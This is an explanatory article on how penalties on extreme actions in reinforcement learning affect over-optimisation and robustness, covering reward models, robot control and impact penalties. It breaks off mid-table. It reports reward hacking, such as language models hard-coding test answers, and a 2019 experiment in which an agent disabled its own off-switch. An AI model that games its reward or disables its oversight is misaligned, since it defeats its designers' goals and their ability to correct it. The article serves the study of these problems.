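# Penalties on extreme behaviour in reinforcement learning, and their effect on over-optimisation and robustness

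## What over-optimisation is and what counts as extreme behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a program gives each action or finished attempt a score called the reward, and training makes the actions that earned high rewards more likely. Training does this by adjusting the policy, the rule for choosing actions, which is usually a neural network that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Engineers use reinforcement learning to teach robots to walk and to turn language models into assistants that answer questions and write code.

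The reward seldom measures exactly what the designers want, and a policy can often get a high reward through extreme behaviour, such as running its motors at full force or writing several pages when one line would be enough. One remedy is to subtract a penalty for the extreme behaviour from the reward. Whether this works depends on how the reward differs from what the designers want, and on what counts as extreme in each case.

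A robot vacuum cleaner might be rewarded for the weight of dust it picks up, when its owner wants a clean floor. The clean floor is the true reward, which the robot cannot measure directly. The weight of dust is a proxy reward, a stand-in that training can measure. At first the two rise together, because picking up dust cleans the floor. But the policy that collects the most dust per hour empties the bin onto the carpet and picks the same dust up again.

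For a language model, the proxy is often another neural network. People read pairs of answers and mark the better one, engineers train a network (the reward model) to predict those marks, and they then train the language model to raise the reward model's score. Developers also add reward signals for particular traits, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how one of these misfired. The company wanted ChatGPT to offer a playful, "nerdy" personality. The true reward was an engaging style, and the proxy was a signal meant to encourage it, but the signal turned out to favour metaphors about creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, it tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

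The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. In its popular wording, a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe the machine-learning version. Early in training, a high proxy reward goes with real quality, but strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards outputs that were scarce in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features dominate the score. Reward hacking means scoring highly on the proxy in a way that defeats its purpose. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists well-known cases, including a racing-game agent that spins in circles to collect points without finishing the race, and language models that pass software tests by hard-coding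 the expected answers.

### How the true score rises and then falls

Over-optimisation means training on a proxy reward past the point where the true reward, or performance on new cases, starts to fall. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones by the same measure, whereas an over-optimised model does get better at raising the proxy, but the proxy itself is flawed. The distinction is not quite sharp, since overfitting can be treated as a special case of Goodhart's law, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The proxy is then the score on a finite set of samples, and the true goal includes everything outside that set.

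Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a test in symbols. Write J_proxy(π) for the average proxy reward of a policy π and J_true(π) for its average true reward. Over-optimisation shows itself when, from one stage of training to the next,

J_proxy(π_next) > J_proxy(π_now) while J_true(π_next) < J_true(π_now).

A proxy can contain errors without causing over-optimisation. If it equals the true reward plus a constant, every score is wrong but the ranking of outputs is still correct, so optimisation does no harm. Over-optimisation depends on whether the errors change the ranking of the outputs that optimisation moves towards.

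Over-optimisation is hard to study because nobody can measure the true reward directly, and asking people to judge outputs throughout training costs too much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the "gold" score, as the true reward. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the answer with the higher gold score was labelled as preferred. This produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons. The researchers held back a tenth for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against a proxy, using the gold model at this stage only to score the results.

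The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, peaked and then declined. The same thing happened with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, so the decline is not specific to one training algorithm. Larger proxy models and more comparison data led to better gold scores, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

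Why should the gold score fall, when it could simply level off? Gao and colleagues have a useful argument here. Suppose the proxy is the true reward X plus independent noise Z, with both normally distributed around zero. Among outputs with proxy score s, the average true reward is then

s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If signal and noise vary equally, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of true reward. True reward therefore keeps rising, so noise of this kind can't explain the decline. Either the noise has a different distribution (heavy-tailed noise, whose extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare, is one candidate) or there is another cause. Gao and colleagues expect the main cause to be what they call extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes outputs outside the range the reward model was trained on. In their example, if longer answers were always better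 in the training data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher without limit. In other experiments, they had seen optimised policies write very long answers where a short one was preferable. Extremal Goodhart remains an interpretation, as the experiments did not separate the possible causes, but it is the main reason to think that penalising extremes might help.

The gold model was also a network, which differed from what people want by an unknown amount, and the policies of 2022 were weak by present standards, but the same pattern has appeared in newer settings. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a weaker language model as a judge to check each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge graded the policy's answers to a separate set of health questions. The stronger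 judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score rose to 72%. In a parallel run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. Yang, Guo and colleagues observe that a fixed bias in a judge would shift its whole curve up or down, but could not make the curve rise and then fall. Other proxies may produce different curves, and Wahi lists several that the theory allows, including steady improvement and decline from the start.

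### The penalised objective

A penalty changes what training maximises. In place of the average proxy reward E[R], the policy maximises

E[R] − λE[c],

where c is a cost that measures the behaviour to be discouraged and λ, the penalty coefficient, sets how much a unit of cost counts against a unit of reward. In robotics the subtraction usually happens at every time step. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) writes the standard form as task reward minus λ times a penalised quantity, with the power that the joints draw as its example. In language models c may be the length of an answer. It may also be a measure of how far the policy has moved from a reference policy, a fixed earlier policy that serves for comparison. That last choice gives the KL penalty, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the most popular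 variant as of 2026.

An invented example shows how a penalty can limit over-optimisation. Let x be the length of an answer in hundreds of words, and let its true value be 6x − x², which reaches its maximum of 9 at 300 words. The proxy reward is 6x, which includes the benefit of length but leaves out the reader's fatigue. Without a penalty, training pushes answers to the longest the system allows. If that is 2,000 words, the proxy reward is 120 and the true value is −280. Subtracting a penalty of λx² from the proxy reward makes the best length x = 3/λ. With λ = 1, this is 300 words, where the true value is highest. With λ = 0.25, it is 1,200 words and the true value is −72. With λ = 3, it is 100 words and the true value is 5, so λ must be chosen carefully, since too strong a penalty also keeps the true value below its maximum.

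The penalty worked here because c varied in the same way as the factor the proxy left out. Penalising exclamation marks instead would have left the answers at 2,000 words.

### What "extreme" can mean

Because c has to match the harm, it matters which kind of extreme behaviour one has in mind. Writers use "extreme" and similar words for at least five different properties.

The simplest form of extreme behaviour is a large action, such as a high motor torque or an answer with a large number of words. An action can also be extreme because it is abrupt, meaning that it differs sharply from the action before it. A crane holding a heavy load works near its full force without jerking, while a robot hand that trembles by a millimetre many times a second never makes a large movement. A penalty on size is therefore high for the crane and very low for the hand, and a penalty on change has the opposite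 effect.

An action can also be extreme if it is improbable under a reference policy. For example, the word "goblin" in a metaphor is short, but a model without the odd incentive would rarely have chosen it. A single goblin did no damage, as OpenAI remarks, and the word became a nuisance only when its use became widespread. Conversely, if the reference policy already rambles, a long, rambling answer is probable, and a penalty on improbability will not discourage it.

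An output can also be extreme because its proxy score is higher than that of almost anything else the policy produces. Many such outputs are good. If a checker gives 1 for a correct sum and 0 for a wrong one, every correct sum gets the top score and is otherwise unremarkable. High scores from a learned reward model deserve more suspicion, because some of them go to outputs that the model overrates. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare tokens (the words or word fragments from which a language model builds text) because some accident in the reward model's training made them score well.

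The last sense is size of effect. *RLVP* (2026), which proposes penalties for agents that carry out tasks in many steps, gives running a destructive command as its example of a bad action that a machine can check. A command that deletes a folder is extreme only in its effect. It may be a dozen characters long, and a model that has learned from programmers' work may assign it a fairly high probability, since programmers type such commands every day. Wahi makes a similar point about the standing instructions that developers give a language model, where adding one line can change behaviour much more than a long addition does.

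These properties can overlap. The bin-emptying vacuum cleaner is probably taking an improbable action that also earns a high score and has a large effect on the carpet. But a penalty measures only one of these properties, so evidence that a length penalty works does not show whether penalties on improbable or destructive actions work.

### Over-optimising one scenario

Training can also produce a policy that performs unevenly, even when the reward is correct. Most policies train on a mixture of scenarios (kinds of situation, task or prompt), and training raises the average reward across them. Over-optimisation of a specific scenario occurs when the policy improves on some scenarios but stagnates or gets worse on others.

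In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems, using a reward that accurately checked the final answer and nothing else. They measured the share of test problems the model could solve at least once in 128 attempts. On the Minerva test set, that share fell from 53.9% before training to 48.8% after training on the full mixture, and on the two other test sets it fell by about one point. Training had improved performance on problems the model already handled well and had done little for the hard ones. When the researchers trained on hard problems alone, the share held up better on all three sets and rose slightly on two.

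Part of the explanation is that training weights prompts unequally. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien et al., 2026) shows that when training maximises the average success rate, a prompt that the policy solves with probability p contributes to the update in proportion to p(1 − p). A prompt that the policy solves half the time gets a weight of 0.25, one that it solves 2% of the time gets about 0.02, and one that it never solves gets 0. Differences between tasks can add to this. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (2025) finds that some tasks produce much larger updates than others and dominate training, although the policy does not learn more from them.

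One can still call this a case of Goodhart's law, where the measure is the average over the training mixture and the goal is broad competence, but it needs a different fix from a faulty reward. Rewarding the racing agent for its finishing position should end the circling, whereas no correction to the marking of any single problem would have helped Nguyen and colleagues' model. Both faults can also occur together, as they did with the goblins. The faulty reward applied only under the nerdy personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions. During training, though, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that personality.

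The case for a penalty is fairly direct when the reward contains an error that raises the score only at some extreme, because penalising that extreme removes the gain. The case is less direct for lopsided training. Suppose a walking robot trains on both smooth floor and gravel, and earns most of its reward by sprinting on the floor with its motors near their limit. A penalty on motor force makes the last bit of sprinting speed less rewarding, which may help the robot learn a gait that also copes with gravel. If the favoured scenario involves nothing extreme, as with easy sums, such a penalty has no effect, and changing how much each task counts is the more obvious tool. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) does this by giving more weight to tasks that score badly and have also stopped improving.

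A length penalty can make the imbalance worse, because hard problems often need long answers. The training recipe in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model, limits this risk by penalising length only on prompts where the policy's success rate exceeds a set threshold. On those prompts, it penalises only successful attempts that are much longer than a reference length taken from other successes on the same prompt.

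## Penalties on the size of an action

An action's size is the easiest to measure of the properties that can make behaviour extreme. At each time step a robot's policy outputs a number for each motor, and engineers usually scale these numbers so that −1 and 1 are the strongest commands in either direction. A penalty on size subtracts an amount from the reward that grows as each number moves away from zero. How well this works depends on how the penalty grows with the action's size and on why the policy was choosing large actions.

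### Why policies run to their limits

If the reward keeps rising with the action, the largest allowed action is best. Much the same is true even when the reward depends only on where the robot ends up. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, using optimal control theory, the mathematics of steering a system as well as possible.

Let s be the state of the system (its positions and speeds) and a the action, which must lie between −1 and 1. The state changes at the rate

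ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)a,

where f describes how the system moves by itself and g how strongly the action pushes it. The controller maximises the total over time of r(s) − c(a), a reward for the state minus a cost for the action. Pontryagin's maximum principle, a classic theorem of the field, gives a condition that the best controller must satisfy at every moment. Its action has to maximise

r(s) − c(a) + p·(f(s) + g(s)a),

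where p measures how much a small change in the state would add to future reward. Only two of these terms contain the action, so the best action maximises ka − c(a), where k = p·g(s) is the future reward that each unit of action brings.

With no action cost, the quantity to maximise is the straight line ka, which is highest at one of its ends. The best action is therefore 1 when k is positive and −1 when k is negative. When k is zero, the condition does not determine the action. The controller therefore switches between full force in one direction and full force in the other, which engineers call bang-bang control.

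An absolute-value cost, c(a) = |a|, adds a third setting, zero, which is the best action when k lies between −1 and 1. Outside that range, full force is still best. A squared cost, c(a) = a², turns the line into a curve that peaks at a = k/2, so the controller acts in proportion to k, the value of acting, up to the limit.

The derivation assumes that time is continuous and that the action enters the equation of motion linearly. Simulated robots receive commands at discrete times, but Seyde and colleagues find the approximation close enough at 40 to 100 commands per second.

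The quickest way to bring a cart to rest at a target is to push as hard as possible one way and then as hard as possible the other way. This is called bang-bang control. It can be the right answer, so a policy that runs at its limits has not necessarily over-optimised anything. Shamass (2026), in *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC*, trained a standard algorithm on this problem, and it needed 31.6 steps on average, against 30.3 for the best controller. When Shamass added a training term that kept pushing actions towards the limits, the new policies used at least 90% of full force on 99% of steps, but the cart reached its target in only 2% of trials because the policies did not switch direction at the right time.

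### The shape of the penalty

A one-dimensional example shows how a penalty's shape matters when the reward contains an error. Suppose an action a between −1 and 1 earns a proxy reward of a, while the true reward is a − a². The a² term is wear caused by effort, which the designers left out of the proxy. The true reward reaches its maximum of 0.25 at a = 0.5. Without a penalty, the policy chooses a = 1 and the true reward is 0, the same as for doing nothing.

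A quadratic penalty, λa², works as it did for the length of answers. When λ is above 1/2, the penalised reward is highest at a = 1/(2λ), so λ = 1 gives the true optimum of 0.5. Doubling λ to 2 lowers the action to 0.25, where the true reward is 0.1875, a quarter less than the maximum. Halving λ to 1/2 loses all of the available reward.

An absolute-value penalty, λ|a|, does not help at any strength. For positive actions the penalised reward is (1 − λ)a, which is linear, so the policy takes full action when λ is below 1 and no action when λ is above 1, both of which have a true reward of 0. At λ = 1, every action from 0 to 1 has the same penalised reward.

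A threshold penalty is zero for actions up to a set size and increases by λ for each unit beyond it. With the threshold at 0.5, any λ above 1 keeps the policy's action at exactly 0.5. The exact value of λ hardly matters in this case, but the designers need to know in advance where to set the threshold.

That knowledge may not apply in other situations. Suppose the action is worth less in some states, so the proxy reward is 0.4a and the true reward is 0.4a − a². The best action is now 0.2. It is still optimal under the quadratic penalty with λ = 1, because the penalty supplies the a² term missing from the proxy. The threshold penalty still allows actions up to 0.5, where the true reward is −0.05.

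A quadratic penalty has no general advantage, though, because a penalty helps to the extent that its shape matches the error in the proxy. If the true reward were a − |a|/2, full action would be best, and the quadratic penalty with λ = 1 would cut the true reward from 0.5 to 0.25.

In some engineering problems, the squared penalty is part of the original goal. *Boundary Control of a Modified Timoshenko-Ehrenfest Beam via Reduced-Order Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy to damp the vibrations of a beam, with a reward that combines the energy of the vibration and a penalty μa² on control effort. The training algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), clips how far each update can change the policy. This clipping does not limit the size of the action, and many small updates can still lead to a policy that always uses full force.

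### What action costs do to learning

Seyde and colleagues also tested how much simulated robots need intermediate actions. A policy for continuous control normally draws each motor's command from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). The researchers replaced the bell curve with a random choice between full force in one direction and full force in the other, with the policy setting the probability of each. They tried this with four training algorithms on simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard benchmark.

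The two-valued policies generally did about as well as the ordinary ones. The ordinary policies could use the whole range, but they mostly chose commands near the extremes on several tasks, including the two-legged walker and the four-legged robot. When the researchers trained two-valued policies to imitate ordinary ones, the imitators did well on every task tested except the humanoid. Two-valued control is still competitive on some tasks. *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (Nooranbakht, Basiri Azad and Bödecker, 2026) compared a new method with several older ones on eight tasks from the suite. A two-valued policy of the 2021 kind earned the highest return on Walker Run, with the new method 3.4% behind.

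Part of the explanation is that fast switching between extremes can approximate a moderate average force, as *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) points out. The same paper notes that this approximation fails on a knife-edge mountain ridge, where a single full-force push to either side is enough to cause a fall. Seyde and colleagues add that a robot's body smooths out sudden changes in its commands. However, the switching wears out real motors and gears, and most of the benchmark rewards don't account for wear.

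Adding a penalty on action size changed the policies much as the theory predicts. In the cart-pole swing-up task, where the reward includes such a penalty, the ordinary policy used full force to swing the pole up and near-zero force to hold it there. A two-valued policy cannot output zero force, so it kept incurring the penalty after the pole was upright. On the four-legged robot, penalties on the size of actions and on changes between them produced smaller and smoother commands. The robot then earned less of the original reward and was only slightly more robust to disturbances such as sensor noise. I would expect even a good penalty to reduce the original reward somewhat, because that reward did not include any benefit from reducing strain on the motors.

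The loss was much larger when rewards were rare. Seyde and colleagues made versions of three tasks that gave no reward until the robot was doing fairly well, and then subtracted half the average squared command from the reward. The ordinary policies ended with returns of about zero. Until they found the reward, they could improve their score only by moving less, which made finding it even less likely. Policies with three settings (full force either way, or none) failed in the same way. The two-valued policies solved the tasks because every action they could take had the same penalty, so the penalty did not favour moving less.

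Large actions seem to be useful early in training, even where the finished policy should avoid them. Nooranbakht and colleagues' method starts with three settings per motor, the two limits and the midpoint, and adds finer ones during training, up to nine in total. When they made all nine available from the start, some training runs collapsed, which is compatible with large actions being useful early on.

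### Extremes that come from the training method

A policy can also be extreme for reasons that have little to do with the reward. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two training methods on the same task, a simulated humanoid in a maze. The share of command components that exceeded 95% of the limit was 0.7% under one method and 92.3% under the other.

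He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, traced one such case to its cause. They used PPO to train a simulated pair of legs with 80 muscles to walk. Each muscle takes a command between 0 and 1, and 89% of the commands were within 0.05 of either limit. When 14 motors replaced the muscles on the same skeleton, about 10% were. Removing the delay in the muscles' response, which the researchers had suspected as the cause, still left 87% of commands near a limit. Walking did not require extreme commands. A policy that drew its commands from a Beta distribution, which has no probability outside the allowed range, put only 15% of them near a limit and earned a slightly higher return.

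The original policy gave each muscle a mean and a spread, drew a number from that bell curve, and clipped it to the range from 0 to 1. An extreme command could therefore come from an extreme mean or from a wide spread. To separate the two causes, He and colleagues recalculated the policy's commands in the states it had visited. With the spread set to zero, 83.8% of commands were still near a limit, and with the means moved to the centre and the spread unchanged, 77.5% were. Either cause was enough by itself, and 82% of the means lay outside the allowed range, so reducing the spread would not have solved the problem.

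The researchers then looked at the entropy bonus, a small reward for randomness that developers often add to PPO to keep the policy exploring. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For a bell curve with standard deviation σ, it equals log σ plus a constant, so the bonus always favours a wider curve, wherever its mean is. But the robot doesn't execute the number drawn from this curve until a further step has squashed it into the allowed range. If the bonus applies to the executed action, it pulls the mean back towards the middle, because a distribution squashed against a limit has low entropy.

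He and colleagues compared three versions of the walking policy, now with a smooth squeezing function (tanh) in place of the cut-off. With the bonus on the bell curve, 71.4% of commands were near a limit, compared with 29.8% with no bonus and 18.8% with the bonus on the executed action. The policy with no bonus had the highest return, at 16,011, compared with 15,539 with the bonus on the executed action and 13,829 with the bonus on the bell curve.

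They repeated the comparison with separate training code on Dog-Stand, in which a simulated dog with 38 actuators has to stand up. They also tested two direct penalties on the means, each without an entropy bonus. One was (λ/2)Σμ², where μ is the mean before squeezing, and the other was (λ/2)Σtanh²μ, which penalises the squeezed mean. They chose each λ so that the penalty's pull on a mean near the limit would match that of the executed-action bonus.

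| Training on Dog-Stand | Actions near a limit | Near a limit with spread set to zero | Typical spread σ | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus on the bell curve | 45.6% | 37.0% | 0.85 | 471 |
| No bonus | 23.6% | 22.3% | 0.27 | 464 |
| Bonus on the executed action | 5.3% | 1.9% | 0.40 | 594 |
| Penalty on μ² | 2.5% | 1.6% | 0.22 | 465 |
| Penalty on tanh²μ | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.23 | 484 |

The penalty on μ² and the bonus on the executed action produced means of almost the same average size, 0.475 and 0.489, but the returns differed by 129 points. The spread was nearly twice as wide with the bonus, which may have helped, but He and colleagues say their comparison does not establish this. Each condition had only three training runs.

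Compared with no bonus, the penalty on μ² removed about nine tenths of the near-limit actions without changing the return, so those actions had been contributing nothing to it. A real dog-shaped robot might well benefit from having fewer of them, but the simulator's return does not account for wear, and the researchers did not test on hardware.

### Penalising value estimates for impossible actions

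Extreme actions can also result from errors in estimating an action's value. Many algorithms train a network to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s, and then train the policy to choose actions with high estimates. In offline reinforcement learning, the network sees only a fixed set of recorded actions, and nothing corrects its estimates for other actions. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) shows that common networks extrapolate roughly linearly beyond the data, so an estimate that is rising at the edge of the recorded actions keeps rising to the limit of the allowed range.

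In one dataset for a simulated hopping robot, the recorded actions averaged 62% of the maximum size, while the actions with the highest estimated values averaged 95%. This closely resembles the extremal Goodhart effect that Gao and colleagues proposed for reward models, with the value network as the flawed proxy.

Charging for all large actions would be a poor remedy, since some of them may be good. The algorithm in the 2025 work, PARS, penalises actions that the robot could never take. During training it samples actions 100 to 1,000 times or more beyond the allowed range and teaches the network to give them Q_min, the lowest value possible in the task. The network minimises

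(error on recorded actions)² + α(Q(s, a_impossible) − Q_min)²,

averaged over samples, where α sets the strength of the penalty. Because the estimates must be very low far outside the range, they tend to bend downwards beyond the data. The wide gap leaves estimates inside the range mostly undisturbed, and performance suffered when the researchers sampled impossible actions too close to it.

PARS also multiplies the rewards by a large constant and normalises the signals inside the network, which makes the network treat unrecorded actions as less similar to recorded ones. On eight datasets in which a four-legged "ant" must cross a maze, PARS averaged 81.6 points, against 60.6 for the best of ten earlier methods. It still averaged about 78 with the same settings for all eight, so tuning does not explain most of the gain. The advantage was small elsewhere, with 77.3 points against 76.3 on a set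 of running and hopping tasks.

The penalty on impossible actions accounts for only part of this. When the researchers added it to IQL, a method that never evaluates unrecorded actions, it made almost no difference, but the reward scaling still helped. That fits the explanation, because IQL does not make the error that the penalty corrects. Varying the penalty's strength, α, from 0.001 to 0.1 had little effect. On one medium-sized maze, though, α = 1 cut the score from 92.0 to 40.5, because the penalty began to interfere with learning from the recorded actions.

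### Small actions with large effects

None of these penalties would stop an agent from deleting a folder with a short command. Listing every harmful effect in advance is impractical, so Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a general measure of effect called attainable utility preservation. It penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue other goals.

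The designers choose n auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each goal i, the agent learns Q_i(s, a), the reward it could still collect for that goal after taking action a. A later version of the method replaces the task reward R with

R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|,

where ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Walking across a room changes these values only slightly, because the agent can walk back. Breaking a vase changes them for every goal that involves the vase. The method relies on a hunch that an action which damages the designers' real goal will usually affect a few arbitrary goals as well. In small grid worlds, five random goals were enough.

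Because the penalty uses an absolute value, it also applies when the agent becomes more capable. An agent that disables its own off-switch can pursue almost any goal for longer, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from doing so. In the 2019 experiments, an agent with a losses-only penalty disabled the switch, but the full-penalty agent, which could plan several steps ahead, did not.

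*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a game on a large grid where cells live or die depending on their neighbours. In one task, the agent earned reward for building grey cells in marked places. The grid also held fragile patterns of green cells. Damaging these did not affect the reward but counted as a side effect. The experiments used a single auxiliary goal, produced by a small network that had learned to compress views of the game into one number. New yellow cells kept appearing at random, so the grid changed even when the agent did nothing.

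On this task the penalised agent earned 111% of the reward of an agent trained with plain PPO and caused 39% of the side effects. A simpler penalty, on any difference between the current grid and the starting grid, usually left the agent with no reward. On tasks where the grid stayed still, however, the simpler penalty prevented side effects about as well or better. On a task that involved removing red cells, Turner and colleagues' method prevented only a quarter of the side effects. The researchers normally raised λ, the strength of the penalty, gradually to 0.1. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

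Penalties on effect have a milder version of the same problem in language-model agents. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could grant favours to other teams, but some favours were traps that could harm an absent team. Penalising harmful favours reduced the share of trap favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of all favours that agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the teams that asked for help fell by the same seven percentage points.

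## Penalties on abrupt actions and energy use in robots

Engineers usually train a robot's policy in a simulator, where falls do no damage and thousands of copies of the robot can run at once. The policy often works well in the simulator but makes the real robot shake, because its commands change sharply many times a second. Shaking wears out gears, overheats motors and drains the battery. The movements can be small, so a penalty on the size of actions can fail to prevent it. Engineers usually penalise the change in action from one step to the next, as well as effort, measured as torque (turning force) or power.

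### How a policy over-optimises its simulator

A policy's return in the simulator is a proxy reward, and its performance on the real robot is the true reward. Training optimises the simulated return, so it can produce behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong.

*Sim-to-Real* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes several such errors in simulating Minitaur, a four-legged robot with eight motors. In the simulator, commands took effect and sensors reported the result immediately, whereas the real robot had a delay. The simulated motors also stayed stable while reacting very strongly to errors, which can make real motors oscillate. A textbook motor model overstated the available torque, and the real robot sank to its feet under a controller that worked in simulation.

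An invented example shows why the delay matters. A robot starts one unit from its target and at each step moves by the distance it last measured. With immediate measurements, it arrives in one step and stays there. If the measurements are one step old, the remaining distance goes 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and never settles. Moving by only half the measured distance makes the robot slower in a simulator without delay. With the delay, however, the distance then goes 1, 0.5, 0, −0.25, −0.25, −0.125, 0 and shrinks towards zero over time.

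Two recent robots also moved differently in reality than in simulation. In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), a policy for a robotic fish commanded a rapid oscillation that the real motor could not reproduce. The paper suggests that a low-fidelity simulator is reliable only for moderate movements like those used to calibrate it, though its experiments do not prove this. *No Eyes, No Problem* (2026) trained a robot hand to rotate Baoding balls in its palm without cameras. The policy that performed best in simulation, at nearly one rotation per second, performed worst on the real hand, where its movements were smaller and slower than in the simulator.

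A simulator that predicts more accurately does not necessarily produce a better policy. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined a neural network that predicts how a four-legged robot will move. Every fine-tuned copy of the network predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, yet most copies produced worse policies. The failed policies strayed 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than the original policy did. This resembles extremal Goodhart, with the simulator in place of the reward model, but the audit did not establish the cause.

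Some shaking occurs even without simulator errors. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, built a toy problem with no noise or complicated physics, in which the best action equalled the gap between the current position and the goal. Standard algorithms still learned something close to bang-bang control and oscillated around the goal. The researchers suspect that policies develop this behaviour early in training and get stuck in it. A smoothness penalty may therefore correct a fault in training as well as one in the simulator.

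### What the penalties measure

Let a_t be the list of motor commands at step t, and let ‖x‖² mean the sum of the squares of the entries of x. Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2025), in *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare three costs that can be subtracted from the reward:

- First difference: λ‖a_t − a_{t−1}‖²
- Second difference: λ‖a_t − 2a_{t−1} + a_{t−2}‖²
- Third difference: λ‖a_t − 3a_{t−1} + 3a_{t−2} − a_{t−3}‖²

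If the commands are positions, these correspond to velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration). The policy also receives its last three actions as inputs, because the reward now depends on them.

A command that rises by 0.1 at every step incurs a penalty of 0.01λ per step under the first formula and none under the other two. A command that alternates between 1 and −1 incurs penalties of 4λ, 16λ and 64λ per step respectively. Higher orders concentrate the penalty on fast shaking, because each extra order multiplies the penalty for a regular oscillation by 4 sin²(π/n), where n is the number of steps in one cycle. This factor is 4 for the fastest possible switching, 1 for a six-step cycle and below 1 for slower movements.

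For effort, a common choice is a penalty on torque, such as λ‖τ‖², where τ lists the torques of the motors. Tan and colleagues instead penalised mechanical power. At each step their reward was

(distance gained) − wΔt|τ·q̇|,

where q̇ lists the speeds of the motors, Δt is the length of the step and w is the penalty's weight. A robot that holds a motionless crouch incurs no cost under this formula, although its motors are heating up.

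Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, penalised the sum of the power that each joint of their four-legged robot lost to friction, τ_f q̇, and as heat in the motor, (τ + τ_f)²/K. τ_f is the torque needed to overcome friction, and K is a constant of the motor. As they increased the weight of this penalty from 0 to 10, the robot's body rose by 2 centimetres, because standing on straighter legs takes less power.

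### Penalising the reward or the training loss

An engineer can subtract such a cost from the reward, or can leave the reward alone and penalise the policy network directly during training. Mysore and colleagues did the latter with a method called CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness). If J(π) is the quantity that the training algorithm normally maximises, CAPS maximises

J(π) − λ_T‖π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})‖ − λ_S‖π(s_t) − π(s̄_t)‖,

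where π(s) is the policy's action in state s, and s̄_t is a copy of s_t with a little random noise added. The temporal term, weighted by λ_T, keeps consecutive actions similar. The spatial term, weighted by λ_S, keeps the response to similar states similar, which limits the effect of sensor noise.

When the reward includes a penalty on abrupt actions, the policy has to learn smooth behaviour by trial and error. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) says that this is the prevailing method for walking robots and that engineers must balance the penalty against the task by hand. CAPS instead computes its penalty from the network's own outputs, so the training program can directly calculate which adjustments would make those outputs smoother.

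The two placements also affect exploration differently. A reward penalty applies to the commands that the robot executes, including the random variation that the policy uses to explore. If each command has mean μ_t and independent noise of variance σ², the expected squared change is

(μ_t − μ_{t−1})² + 2σ²,

so the penalty discourages exploration along with shaking. A penalty in the training loss can compare the means alone. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cite earlier work in which reward penalties made oscillation worse when rewards were rare.

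Reward penalties have one advantage over CAPS. They change the estimates of future reward, which CAPS does not, so a policy can learn to avoid situations that will later require a sudden movement.

### What smoothness costs in simulation

Ahmed and colleagues tested their three reward penalties on four simulated tasks, using PPO with five training runs per condition and λ = 0.1 throughout. In the table, the first number is the average return and the second is the standard deviation of the third difference, where lower means smoother.

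| Penalty | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Reacher | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,052 / 6.81 | 1,977 / 8.01 | −6 / 0.158 | 204 / 2.52 |
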